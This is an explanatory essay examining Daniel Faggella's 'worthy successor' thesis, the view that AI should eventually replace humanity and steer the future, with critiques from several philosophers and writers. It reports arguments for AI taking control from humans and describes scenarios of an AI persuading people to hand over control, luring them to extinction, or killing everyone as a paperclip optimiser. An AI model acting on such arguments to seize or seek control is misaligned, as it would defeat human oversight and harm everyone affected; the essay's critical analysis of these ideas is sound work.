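# Daniel Faggella's "worthy successor" thesis

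## What is the worthy successor thesis, and who proposed it?

The worthy successor thesis, proposed by Daniel Faggella, holds that the moral aim of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is to create a successor to humanity so capable and morally valuable that people would want it, rather than themselves, to set the course of life. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. Faggella is an AI market researcher who hosts a podcast called The Trajectory. He doubts that humans can stay in charge of the future forever and does not think they should make that their goal.

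Faggella's successor is posthuman. Humans would have built it, or it would descend from them, but it would no longer be human in body, mind or values. Faggella often uses "AGI" for systems far beyond the human level, and Sutner reports in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* that he imagines a successor that could "populate galaxies" and perhaps "escape into other dimensions".

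The thesis combines a forecast with an ideal. In the same interview, Faggella predicted that humanity would fade out not long after AGI arrives. He expected people to have little control over this, and thought they might at best secure "a nice way of bowing out". Someone could accept that forecast and want a decent heir only because the alternative is a bad one. Saying that people ought to choose a worthy successor even if they could keep their place is a much stronger claim. *Why I am not a successionist* agrees that building a worthy successor makes sense if extinction is nearly inevitable, but rejects the idea that an AI could be "better" in a way that should make us choose it. Faggella's founding essay is titled *A Worthy Successor – The Purpose of AGI*, which suits the stronger claim, since a purpose is something one would pursue without being forced to.

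### Faggella and The Trajectory

Faggella founded and runs Emerj Artificial Intelligence Research, a research and publishing firm that also produces a podcast on AI in business. He has interviewed nearly 1,000 AI leaders, according to Koetsier in *After AGI with Dan Faggella*. In *AI After Us*, he and the journalist Robert Wright (2026) discussed how positive psychology, the study of what makes human lives go well, had led Faggella to AI. He publishes his philosophical essays on his personal website, separately from the firm's market research.

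The phrase "worthy successor" was in public use by the spring of 2024. Emerj (2024) announced The Trajectory on 11 March, with a preview of an interview in which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio explained why he had changed his mind about the implications of AGI. Faggella also spoke that year at the Beneficial AGI conference in Panama City. Two podcast hosts who had attended then interviewed him for London Futurists' *The Political Singularity and a Worthy Successor, with Daniel Faggella*. On 3 May, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, released its interview *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* (2024). About a quarter of an hour of the interview is about what a worthy successor is, straight after a segment on whether humanity should eventually create AGI at all.

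Faggella began putting his question to other people in the "Worthy Successor" interview series, which opened on 26 July 2024 with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to the podcast directory podm8. A later CastFox listing dates the thirtieth episode to 22 May 2026. Other series on the same show cover AGI governance and US-China relations, so the show combines the philosophical project with a practical one about who holds power over the technology and what their incentives are.

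Not all of the prominent guests on The Trajectory support Faggella's thesis. The episode titles range from the cosmologist Martin Rees's "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside" to the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram's doubt that a "successor" exists in any clear sense. Bostrom's episode concerns an AGI that "saves room for us", and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's concerns one that develops human values further without replacing them. In *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the word for a civilisation that has grown wiser, not for a machine. He sees AI as a set of tools that might help people think more clearly and do better philosophy. Under this definition, humans don't have to hand anything over to machines, which is the part of Faggella's thesis that most people find alarming.

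Faggella's framing has widened too. The show's older description included the question of "how we should define and create a worthy successor". By early 2026, the description on The Trajectory referred to "AGI and man-machine merger" and "a good trajectory for future life". Merger allows for a posthuman future without a separate machine heir, and "trajectory" suggests a process rather than the single being suggested by "successor". This is weak evidence that he changed his mind, since a podcast description is partly advertising. The interview series also kept its name, and the new description still assumes that life will expand beyond humanity.

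### Two definitions of a worthy successor

Faggella has defined "worthy successor" in at least two ways that are not equivalent. In a passage that Sutner quotes, Faggella calls it an entity that surpasses all of humanity in capability, intelligence, and "ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value". The other definition, which WIRED reported in June 2025, describes an intelligence that you would gladly let decide the future of life in humanity's place.

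The word "subsequently" makes moral value a consequence of the other items on the list, so an entity that can do more, understand more and last longer is for that reason worth more. Read strictly, the definition would make any AI able to outthink and outlast humanity a worthy successor, even one that felt nothing and cared about nothing. Faggella clearly does not want that result, since he asks in the same interview whether humanity's exit will be friendly or bad. Either capability has to mean more than the power to get things done, or the definition is missing a condition. Faggella tries to supply the broader meaning with his concept of potentia, the powers by which a living thing persists and acts.

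Under the definition reported by WIRED, a successor is worthy if you would prefer its rule to humanity's, whatever your reasons. One advantage of this definition is that someone can accept it and still conclude that nothing will ever qualify. But because any reason counts, two people who agree on every fact about a system may disagree about whether it is worthy, and they can't use the definition to settle the matter. Another problem is that the judge is assumed to be much less intelligent than the system being judged. Such a system might be very good at persuading people to be glad to hand over control, so their gladness would be poor evidence that it is worthy.

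The two definitions agree only for someone who already thinks that greater powers make for greater moral value. Faggella thinks this, which may be why he seems to move between them easily. Anyone who doesn't would need an argument to get from "more capable" to "I would want it to rule." Second-hand accounts tend to blur this step further. Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* gives the premise as an AI so superior, morally and intellectually, that it *should* guide life on Earth, while Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an AI so impressive that we would *want* it to replace us. The first is a stronger claim because it implies that we have a duty to yield.

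### Successionism and its two forms

The thesis belongs to a family of views that the AI researcher Andrew Critch named successionism, which hold that AI should replace humanity or may rightly do so. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on how such ideas spread, describes them as ideologies that present the replacement of humanity as desirable, heroic, inevitable or some mixture of these. Faggella's forecast presents it as inevitable, and his ideal of a worthy successor presents it as desirable.

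The name covers two distinct claims. Control successionism is the claim that humans should stop steering the future. In a mild form, it might mean only letting incorruptible AI systems run institutions that people now run badly, while people still decide what the institutions are for. In its strong form, the AI also decides the goals, for the world and perhaps for individual lives. Experiential successionism is the claim that a universe with AI minds but no humans or other organic creatures could be as good as ours or better.

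One can hold either claim without the other. An AI might govern a planet of contented people solely for the sake of their experiences. Humans might also keep political authority permanently while granting that the joys and pains of digital minds count as much as their own. The two claims therefore face different objections. Doubt about whether machines can be conscious damages the experiential claim but barely affects the claim that machines would make better rulers.

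Faggella makes both claims. The definition reported by WIRED includes control, since the successor receives the power to decide life's future. He made the experiential claim most clearly in a talk in New York in September 2025. According to Vox, he asked the audience to consider that the flame of consciousness, the capacity for experience and moral value, may be the most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is the torch now carrying it but may not be the best carrier. If AI could spread the flame further and produce forms of bliss that people cannot imagine, he asked, should we not let it? The rest of the talk left little doubt about his answer. He called it silly to try to preserve the species as it is, and contrasted the "cosmic questions" with a morality tied "eternally to 23 chromosomes".

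The idea of a machine successor predates Faggella. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec foresaw a postbiological world in which intelligent machines outgrow the people who made them, and he regarded those machines as humanity's offspring. In *Robot* (1999), he held that people should give these descendants every advantage and then step aside. His argument relies heavily on the comparison with children, because parents do not normally count it a catastrophe to be outlived and surpassed. Critics dispute whether machines relate to humanity as children do to parents. By 2015 the idea had reached the top of the technology industry. Vox recounts that the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk that year of "speciesism", an unjustified preference for one's own species, because Musk would not agree that digital minds should be allowed to take over. Faggella adds the condition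 that the successor must be worthy, not just a digital mind.

### The symposia in San Francisco and New York

In June 2025 Faggella held a symposium called "Worthy Successor" for about 100 people in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. Today's General Counsel reports that the guests came from major AI laboratories and intellectual circles, and that the speakers included the writer Ginevra Davis and the philosopher Michael Edward Johnson. The talks dealt with consciousness, ethics and the moral direction of AI. Johnson was an apt choice because he wants to turn the study of consciousness into an exact science, and without a way to tell whether a machine has experiences, nobody can know whether a successor has continued consciousness or ended it.

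Faggella's account of the audience was grander. In a LinkedIn post that Futurism's *Perchance to Dream* quotes, he listed founders of AI companies valued at between $100 million and $5 billion and "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI". As the host, he had an interest in making the audience sound important. He told WIRED that he held the event because people at the big laboratories know that AGI is likely to end humanity but "don't talk about it because the incentives don't permit it".

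The second symposium took place in September 2025 at the New York Academy of Sciences, by invitation only. A Vox reporter attended after agreeing to name only the keynote speakers. The reporter found staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI there, along with people from think tanks that shape the US government's AI policy. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued for AI as a tool of human flourishing. Faggella thanked him for his courage and told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

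Over drinks afterwards, the rest disagreed with one another. Some were transhumanists, who want technology to remake the human species and hope that some version of it will continue. A biologist wanted AI to work out how humans and machines should merge and then to direct its own evolution, and accepted that not everyone would survive. A researcher from one of the major AI companies said it would be fine if no humans survived. He reasoned that the human spirit would in some sense live on, because AI systems learned from human text. This argument is weak as it stands, because a library also preserves human text, and no one thinks a library could replace living people. The remark is still the most direct evidence from either event that someone employed at a leading laboratory accepts human extinction.

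Vox concluded that the view is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential, but the symposia show only that employees of leading laboratories will spend an evening or a day discussing the replacement of humanity, and that at least one of them welcomes the prospect. They do not show how many colleagues agree. Faggella invited the guests, people can attend without agreeing, as Carson did, and no laboratory sent its employees to state its position. Faggella also joked that this was the only room in the country with a successionist majority. If that is true, successionists are not a majority at the laboratories.

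Other reporting also suggests that some people in the industry hold this view, but it gives no numbers. The journalist Jasmine Sun, whom Qureshi (2026) interviewed about the subcultures of San Francisco, lists belief in building humanity's worthy successor among the motives of people who make frontier AI, along with sincere optimism for humanity, technological determinism and fear of ending up in a permanent underclass. In a Wall Street Journal essay, David A. Price calls those in the industry who would accept such an outcome the "cheerful apocalyptics". Landymore's article on the essay, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, has a headline stronger than its contents, which concern people who are "pretty okay" with being replaced. Faggella would answer that others in the industry stay silent because of their incentives. That may be so, but people would be just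 as silent at a laboratory where hardly anyone held the view.

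## What is potentia, and does it justify a successor to humanity?

Potentia is Faggella's name for the powers by which a living thing persists and acts. The term covers bodily powers such as a shell, venom or good eyesight, and mental ones such as memory, planning and language. It can also include capacities for feeling, since pain steers an animal away from injury and affection holds a group together. Faggella thinks of potentia as a stock that has grown through evolution, and he wants it to keep growing after humanity.

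This breadth matters to Faggella's claim that moral value follows from capability, because if potentia includes the power to understand and to feel, a being with more of it might well be worth more. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, tentatively glosses potentia as "the spark of life" and finds Faggella's thinking mystical. Because a spark is either present or absent, this gloss misses that potentia comes in degrees, which Faggella uses to rank one kind of being above another.

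### What Faggella takes from Spinoza

The word comes from the Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who argued in his *Ethics* (1677) that each thing strives, as far as it can, to persevere in its being. He called this striving *conatus* and identified it with the thing's power (*potentia*) and its actual essence. In this view, a horse is a horse because of its particular way of keeping itself going and affecting the world. Spinoza also based his account of the emotions on this idea, treating joy as the passage to a greater power of acting and sadness as the passage to a lesser one.

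Critical Legal Thinking's *Power (potentia)* (2013) describes potentia as a key element of Spinoza's theories of natural right and of *imperium*, or sovereign rule. Scholars often distinguish potentia, a thing's own power to act, from *potestas*, authority over others. The show notes of The Trajectory list an essay by Faggella called "Potentia and Potestas", about finding a "Goldilocks Zone" for the governance of AGI. The title suggests that he wants enough authority to keep the technology in check but not so much that it stifles the growth of life's powers.

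Spinoza's potentia belongs to a particular being. Faggella adds the idea of a stock of potentia that can pass from one species to another and keep growing, and he makes that growth a moral aim for everyone.

Spinoza, from whom Faggella takes the word *potentia*, would probably have rejected both the ranking of species and the duty to climb it. In the preface to the fourth part of the *Ethics*, he explains that becoming more perfect does not mean turning into something else. Changing a horze into a man would destroy the horse just as much as changing it into an insect. By the same reasoning, replacing humanity with something greater would end human power, however much power the replacement had. Spinoza also denied that nature has any goals, and he thought that only outside causes can destroy a thing, which makes it hard to see how a species could fulfil its nature by making way for another.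 Faggella can use the word without accepting Spinoza's system, but he then has to defend the ranking and the duty with other arguments.

### The argument from evolution

Faggella's moral argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution has widened what living things can do and feel.
2. Each widening made new goods possible. People have friendship, music and mathematics, none of which a horseshoe crab can enjoy or even conceive of.
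3. Minds much greater than ours could open up goods that are just as far beyond us.
4. The value lies in these capacities and what they make possible, and not in the species that happens to have them.
5. If life stopped at humanity, it would therefore miss most of the value it could have reached, so people ought to create something that can go further.

Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to one torch to illustrate his claim that value does not lie in the species. Anyone who accepts the comparison will find it odd to care more about humanity than about consciousness.

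However, creating a successor does not require ending humanity. People who care only that the flame continues have a reason to create as many kinds of beings to carry it as they can, and they would need a further reason to let humanity die out. They might argue that humans use resources that a successor would use better. They would then have to show that a universe with room for galaxies full of new minds has no room for one inhabited planet. Faggella also has to assume that the successor is conscious, since a machine with great abilities but no experiences would not carry the flame.

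### Does past growth predict more?

The history of life is weaker evidence for Faggella's argument than he suggests. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that evolution has no general drive towards complexity. Life began about as simple as it can be, so random change could only extend its range towards greater complexity. A few lineages became very complex, while bacteria remained the most common form of life. Many lineages have also lost powers. Tapeworms have no gut, and some cave fish have no working eyes.

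This weakens Faggella's argument only slightly, because people would build the successor deliberately rather than wait for natural selection. His argument requires only that greater minds are possible. Shapiro, who no longer believes in a machine successor, still accepts that they are. He draws on the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, which sorts living things by how much of themselves they can change. Genes more or less fix the behaviour of trees and insects, humans can learn and pass on ideas, and machines could redesign both their software and their hardware. Shapiro sees no scientific or engineering reason why humans must always be superior to machines, and this seems right.

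But Tegmark's scale measures flexibility, and a being that can rewrite every part of itself can also make itself worse. Faggella relies on the comparison with the horseshoe crab to argue that greater powers lead to greater goods, but the result depends on which powers one counts. Horseshoe crabs have existed for about 445 million years, and *Homo sapiens* for about 300,000. Judged by persistence, which is half of the definition of potentia, the crabs are ahead by a factor of more than a thousand. Humans come out ahead only if thinking and feeling count for far more than lasting. Most people would agree that they do, but they would be relying on a human sense of what is worth having. They can't judge a far greater mind in the same way, because its goods are supposed to be ones that humans cannot conceive of.

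The comparison also leaves out the suffering that evolution produced. The capacities that gave people music and friendship also gave them humiliation, grief and the dread of death, and allowed them to invent torture. A mind with a wider range of feeling than ours might also suffer in ways we can't imagine. The evolutionary record supports the claim that more would be at stake in the lives of greater minds, but not that those lives would be good.

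### From a fact about evolution to a duty

Even if evolution had been adding value to the world for half a billion years, it would not follow that anyone had to continue the process. David Hume pointed out in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality often move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Evolution also produced wasps whose larvae eat caterpillars alive, and nobody thinks people have a duty to make such parasitism more common.

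Faggella can avoid the fallacy by adding a moral premise that more potentia is better. The argument is then logically valid, but it depends almost entirely on the new premise, which the history of life only illustrates. An appeal to consistency is more promising. Most people are glad that life did not stop at the horseshoe crab. The argument would be that if they think it would have been a terrible loss for the crabs to halt evolution for their own sake, they cannot consistently halt it for the sake of humans.

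This is a good question, and I suspect it accounts for much of the argument's pull on people who work in AI.

 

There are two answers to this argument. First, being glad of an outcome does not commit anyone to bringing about another like it. Someone whose grandparents met because of a war can be glad to exist without thinking that people should start wars so that more couples can meet. Second, horseshoe crabs are still here. Humans do not descend from them and did not have to replace them, so in this example new goods arrived alongside old ones. The example is also a warning about living beside a more capable species, since drug companies catch horseshoe crabs and drain some of their blood to test medicines for bacterial contamination.

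### Must people create greater minds?

Even if a world with greater minds would be better, people might have no duty to create them. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Most couples who decide against having children do not think they have wronged the children they might have had. If Narveson is right, people would wrong nobody by choosing not to create a successor.

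Faggella's conclusion fits better with the total view in population ethics, which ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being in them, whoever has it. On this view, failing to create a galaxy of blissful minds would be a very large loss. But the total view also implies that it would be right to kill a contented person painlessly if someone slightly happier took their place and nothing else changed. Many people see this as a reason to reject the view, or at least to limit it with rights for those who already exist. Given such rights, people might have good reason to create greater minds but could not sacrifice living humans to do so. Shapiro reads Faggella as claiming that humans have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside, but even a very good argument for creating that species would not establish a duty to step aside.

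### Is potentia more than a new word?

One critic of successionism objects that every attempt to name a single source of value runs into the same problem, and that potentia only hides it. People in technology often propose complexity, for example, on the grounds that brains, societies and most other things worth caring about are complex. That proposal becomes hard to defend once they define complexity and ask what would have the most of it.

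The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols, a standard measure in computer science, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have very low complexity because a short program can print them. Shakespeare's complete works come to about 5 million characters, or 40 million bits in a simple encoding. Ordinary compression software can reduce them to about a quarter of that, so their complexity is at most about 10 million bits. A record of 40 million coin tosses would almost certainly have a complexity close to 40 million bits. This is because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs shorter than n − 20 bits, so fewer than one string in a million can be printed by a program that saves more than 20 bits. If value were Kolmogorov complexity, the coin tosses would therefore have at least about four times the value of Shakespeare's complete works.

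Other measures also make poor goals. Entropy, roughly the disorder of a physical system, is greatest when matter has dispersed into a uniform gas, while negentropy, the shortfall from that maximum, is greatest when everything is motionless at absolute zero. The critic suspects that "intelligence" avoids this objection only because nobody has defined it mathematically, and that Faggella avoids it by inventing a word with no definition to test.

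Potentia is specific enough for a rough test. An AI that turned every galaxy within reach into copies of itself, and that no rival or accident could destroy, would persist and act about as well as anything could. It might also spend its whole existence guarding and copying itself. Faggella would surely say he didn't mean this, since he hopes for new forms of bliss. But then he has to say which powers matter and how much each counts, and that list would be his real theory of value.

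Nobody can define happiness or love precisely either, as the critic admits. But vagueness matters much more in potentia, because potentia is supposed to justify handing over the future, perhaps irreversibly. People weigh happiness and love against many other values, which keeps them from taking either to an extreme.

The critic also imagines a forest lover meeting an enthusiast who offers to replace the forest with plastic plants and drones that provide more greenness, rustling, birdsong, or anything else the forest lover likes. The enthusiast can promise to outdo any list of good features the forest lover gives, and something would still be missing. A reader replied that this was a straw man, because plastic plants obviously make a worse forest. A better one, the reader said, might have redwood-sized trees, more kinds of animals and no ticks, and most people who love forests would be delighted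 by it. The reply shows that radical improvement is possible, but it works because people can inspect the new forest and judge it by what they already care about. The same reader would not want it to replace every forest on Earth.

### Potentia as open-ended growth

A defender of Faggella offered a more direct answer to the problem of absurd maximums. The defender reads potentia as the process by which life becomes more complex in an open-ended way while respecting the individuality of humans, rather than as a quantity that could be increased to infinity. On this reading, AI need not replace humanity at all, and the question for a worthy successor is what kind of process should shape the future, such as how decentralised it should be and how open to new experience.

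This reading rules out the worst cases, such as a universe of identical copies or a cloud of gas, because both have stopped producing anything new. But the defender offered it only as a personal reading of Faggella, whose own words support about half of it. His interest in a "trajectory" for future life fits the idea of an open-ended process, and one of his guests described intelligence as operating on the scale of a planet. Respect for individual humans is much harder to find. Faggella called it silly to try to preserve the species as it is, and The Trajectory still presents the series as a search for posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity".

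His essay *Muses, not Sirens* suggests the same on a smaller scale. It recommends that men use AI companions to push themselves to concentrate and work harder. The critic takes this advice as a sign of what potentia leaves out, because it treats love as valuable for the output it produces. Advice about one technology is weak evidence about a whole theory of value, but it does not suggest that Faggella puts individual relationships first. A version of potentia that protected individuals would be more attractive than his, and it would also remove most of the case for replacing them.

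### Value to whom?

The Vox journalist Sigal Samuel and the philosopher Shannon Vallor object that value is always value to someone. Faggella asks what would be best for the cosmos, but the cosmos does not want anything. The philosopher Bernard Williams developed the point in "The Human Prejudice", arguing that there is no cosmic point of view from which humans could be important or unimportant. People who give humans special weight are therefore not mistaken about humanity's rank in the universe, because there is no such rank. Williams imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude that the world would go better if they took charge of humans or removed them. He thought that humans could reasonably side with their own kind, even if they could not fault the aliens' reasoning.

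This objection removes Faggella's claim to speak for something higher than human preference. His cosmic perspective becomes one of the things that some humans happen to care about, and those who don't share it are not failing to see a fact. The objection does not show that AI minds would lack value. If they had experiences, things could go well or badly for them, and their lives would have value to them. Nor does it stop someone from preferring a posthuman future, since people can care about things other than people, as Williams accepted.

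Nina Panickssery, in *Why I am not a successionist*, defends partiality more directly. She agrees that a definition of moral value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. She objects to succession because she prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her family to strangers with similar qualities. She would not have her relatives killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them. She would accept very gradual change in which each generation gives rise to the next and endorses it. She contrasts this with a scenario in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas eventually become wise and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet.

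Faggella regards this kind of loyalty as arbitrary and mocks the hope of an "Eternal Hominid Kingdom". He has a point against the view that only *Homo sapiens* can matter, which implies that the suffering of a dog or an intelligent alien counts for nothing. The history of racism and sexism is a good reason to distrust any moral line drawn around one's own group. But Panickssery does not claim that only humans matter. A mother can save her own child first without thinking that other children matter less in themselves, and few people would ask her to justify the choice by showing that her child was objectively better.

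Partiality also has difficulties. One reader who disagrees with successionism feels no more attached to humans living 10,000 years from now than to a posthuman AI civilisation, and doesn't expect either to be closer to today's values. Panickssery's argument gives such a person no reason to favour the future humans. Another reader points out that if everyone may pursue their own goals without justifying them to others, so may AI developers and a powerful AI. Humans' preference for their own kind would then protect them only while they were strong enough to enforce it.

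The comparison with families suggests a way to limit the damage. Parents may favour their children, but they may not rob the neighbours to do it, and the neighbours may not take the children's home because they would make better use of it. Under a rule like this, humans could decline to create their replacements and refuse to make way for them, but would still owe decent treatment to any conscious machines they had already made. Panickssery's acceptance of gradual change also leaves room for descendants who are no longer human, provided each generation has a real say in what comes next.

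## What would make a successor worthy?

Faggella has given two lists of the qualities that would make a successor worthy. The older one, which Sutner quotes, derives moral value from capability, intelligence and the ability to survive. By June 2025 his list had only two requirements. WIRED reported that in the closing talk of his San Francisco symposium, he called for a successor that is conscious and has "autopoiesis", by which he meant the ability to evolve and generate new experiences.

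In 2024, Faggella told Koetsier that future machines might be a billion times superior to people in speed, creativity and qualia, the felt qualities of experience. He was then treating qualia as one of a machine's many powers. He has since made consciousness a separate requirement, so an unfeeling machine can no longer qualify. In effect, he admits that a machine could have every other power and still lack moral value.

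### Why consciousness and autopoiesis?

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term autopoiesis in the early 1970s to explain what makes something alive. A cell's membrane holds in the chemicals whose reactions build and repair the membrane, so the cell keeps producing itself. Autopoiesis in this sense is mostly about staying the same, and a bacterium can maintain itself for its whole life without doing anything new. Faggella adds evolution and novelty, which brings the term close to his own potentia. In effect he has divided potentia into two parts, feeling and the ability to persist and grow.

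According to WIRED, Faggella drew on Spinoza and Nietzsche to argue that most of the value in the universe is still undiscovered and that people should build something able to find it. Such a being would have to grow to reach new goods and be conscious to enjoy them. Growth without consciousness would be worthless, because a galaxy full of machines that feel nothing contains no more joy than an empty one. Faggella would also have little reason to want a successor that was conscious but could not grow, since people, and probably mice, are already conscious.

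A machine that maintained and remade itself might still feel nothing. In *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (2022), the philosopher Evan Thompson examined the idea that every living thing feels. Even a bacterium responds differently to what helps it and what harms it, and Thompson thinks one can plausibly argue that such responses involve feeling. But he finds no argument that shows that whatever responds to things as good or bad also feels pleasure or pain. He also finds the case for limiting sentience to animals inconclusive.

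### Three imagined successors

Three imagined successors, none of them Faggella's own examples, help to show which minds would meet his requirements.

A powerful optimiser that feels nothing would not qualify under Faggella's newer definition. The blogger Scott Alexander describes such a machine in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). It kills everyone, turns the galaxy into paperclips and does science only when that helps it make more paperclips. It would meet the older definition, read strictly, and would even be autopoietic in the biologists' sense if it kept rebuilding itself. But a machine without consciousness can't generate new experiences, so it fails both of the newer requirements. Faggella clearly wants to exclude such a machine. He told Koetsier that people can't take "the first thing that smells like strong AI", give it a huge number of processors and expect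 value to flower across the galaxy.

Faggella would have to reject a mind that is conscious and perfectly happy but never evolves or finds new kinds of experience. Some of his guests might judge it more favourably. podm8 lists an interview with the entrepreneur Kristian Rönn under the title "A Blissful Successor Beyond Darwinian Life", and one with the philosopher Peter Singer whose title mentions both optimising the future for joy and exploring the good. Faggella would object that the blissful mind has stopped looking for anything better. But the mind does not miss what it never finds, so it is hard to identify anyone who is worse off.

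A growing civilisation of conscious AIs, with no humans left, would meet both requirements. So would a civilisation whose members lived in ever more varied kinds of agony, or one that took creative pleasure in tormenting other species. Faggella often speaks of bliss, so he must want the experiences to be good, but neither consciousness nor autopoiesis guarantees that they will be, or that the successor will be kind or fair. This is a serious omission, since he wants the successor to decide the future of life.

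Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes a rival set of conditions in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, arguing that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral questions and change their values as a result, once those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. These are qualities of a good decision-maker, whereas Faggella's are qualities of a being whose existence matters. An AI could have either set without the other, so someone who means to give a successor both the power to rule and humanity's place in the universe should require both.

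Faggella's two requirements also don't determine how to rank a successor that is strong on one and weak on the other. If he scored each trait and added the scores, the paperclip machine could make up for its lack of feeling by growing. Multiplying the scores would give the machine zero, which fits his intentions better.

Over long periods, though, a growing mind would usually have more good experience in total. Suppose that the blissful mind has a million units of good experience every century, while a much dimmer mind has one unit in the first century and doubles that amount each century. After 20 doublings the dim mind has more than a million units per century, and after 25 centuries it has had more good experience altogether, which is a short time compared with the billions of years the universe has left. Anyone who expects growth to continue would therefore choose the growing mind, however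 little it felt at the start. But the result depends entirely on the doubling, and no physical process can double forever.

### What would happen to people?

Neither of Faggella's requirements mentions humans. He hopes a successor would treat them well, but he does not make this a test of its worth. He told Koetsier that nobody lets goldfinches or woodlice set policy on criminal law or sewers, and he expects people to be about as relevant to the minds that come after them. He finds the idea of merging with those minds lovely, but thinks people would need a childlike belief in their own specialness to expect to contribute much.

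Alexander is also doubtful about merger. He points out that for about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and chess engines could beat engines alone, but that the human no longer adds anything. He expects a similar period for AI in general, and thinks it will end before anyone can merge a brain with a machine.

This leaves people dependent on what Faggella calls "a bit of charity". At most, he hopes the successor will upload individual minds into a "sugar cube" of computing hardware and simulate a trillion years of bliss for them, perhaps in six hours of Earth time. It would then "do something actually productive with that compute". This remark is the best clue to how he ranks bliss against growth, because he assumes the hardware has better uses than a trillion years of happiness.

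Faggella's figures suggest that he could ask more of a successor. If a computer the size of a sugar cube can produce a trillion years of bliss in six hours, a being with planets full of computers could look after everyone with a tiny fraction of its resources. Refusing would be a sign of indifference and a good reason to call it unworthy. Faggella could therefore require a successor to treat living people decently without giving up any of his hopes for the galaxy. He would also have to say whether an uploaded copy is the same person as the original, because if it isn't, the original person gets nothing from the upload.

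Faggella's requirements concern only what a successor is like, but Alexander also cares how it treats people and how it comes to replace them. He imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill humanity and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than people and presumably have hopes and dreams, yet he bets that even Larry Page would side with the humans. Alexander thinks that basic rights to life, liberty and property outweigh any comparison between the species, and that aliens who ignore these rights are not as superior as they believe. He would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that did not want to replace people by force.

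Ruling out force may not protect people much. In Alexander's optimistic story, humans might die out because they enjoy sexbots more than real relationships. Faggella told Koetsier that people need hardly any new technology to spend most of their time in worlds that AI tailors to them, perhaps with a purple sky and a dragon outside the window. A species that dwindled this way would have suffered no violence, but if the AI had designed the temptations, it would be hard to say that people had freely chosen to disappear.

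### Other standards of worthiness

Alexander also wants a successor to be conscious, and he thinks a universe that lost consciousness forever might be a total loss. He would be more willing to accept AIs that were clearly distinct individuals. Developers already run millions of copies of a model, and he is not sure whether many copies working together would resemble a nation or a single hive mind.

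He also hopes for art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Some of these would probably survive in any capable AI, since even one built only to make paperclips would need physics. But an AI that developers had optimised solely for one goal could lack art and music, because art may come partly from people's wish to show off to one another, and music may be an accident of how human brains work.

These conditions are narrower than autopoiesis. Faggella could accept one vast mind that kept discovering new experiences, while Alexander would hesitate. Alexander is saying what would make him comfortable giving up the future, so his own values are relevant even if, as a critic could object, individuality and music are just things humans happen to like.

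The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach proposes a standard based on time. He thinks people should ideally build agents that play the longest possible games, which means holding off entropy, the drift of things into disorder, for as long as possible "by doing interesting stuff". A cancer plays a shorter game than the body it grows in, because it usually kills the body and dies with it. Bach explained this idea on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Joscha Bach*), and his later interview with Faggella, The Trajectory's *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, takes its title from it.

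Bach's standard would count against a reckless AI that used up everything it depended on, but it would protect people only while the AI needed them. A cancer can't live without its host, but an AI that ran its own power stations and chip factories could play a very long game without humans. The standard also doesn't require consciousness, unless "interesting" means interesting to someone who can enjoy it. Bach has a further reason to welcome machine descendants. The Inside View's *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI* discusses caring equally about "mindchildren" and actual children. Parents who did so would have a reason to treat their machines well, but this wouldn't give the machines a reason to treat them well in return.

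Joe Carlsmith's idea of a worthy successor is a wiser civilisation that uses AI as a tool. He hopes that people could also become "truer to what is actually good", according to The Trajectory. Nobody has to complete a list of requirements now, because people can improve their understanding of what is good before making any irreversible choice. This is a large advantage over Faggella's approach, which relies on present-day humans to recognise the qualities that matter in minds far greater than theirs. Carlsmith's approach works only if people stay in control long enough to become wiser, and if AI does not steer them towards conclusions that suit its makers.

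Two other guests, as Faggella describes them, give very different answers. Faggella told Koetsier that Yoshua Bengio is open to something beyond humanity eventually taking over, but wants the change to be gradual and to keep a core of human values. Bengio also wants sympathy for people alive now, and warns against assuming that whatever an arms race produces first will be good. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives posthuman minds no value, even if their experiences were far richer than ours. For him, value continues through his own consciousness and his children. No list of requirements could persuade someone with this view, because they would object to any successor, however good.

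### Can anyone tell whether a machine is conscious?

Even if Faggella gave equal weight to consciousness and autopoiesis, developers might come to rely on autopoiesis because they could measure it. Engineers can observe a machine repairing itself, redesigning itself and learning new skills, but they can't observe whether it feels anything.

Asking a machine whether it is conscious doesn't help much. Language models learn from text in which people describe their feelings, so a model can produce similar descriptions whether or not it feels anything. Developers can also train it to say that it is or isn't conscious.

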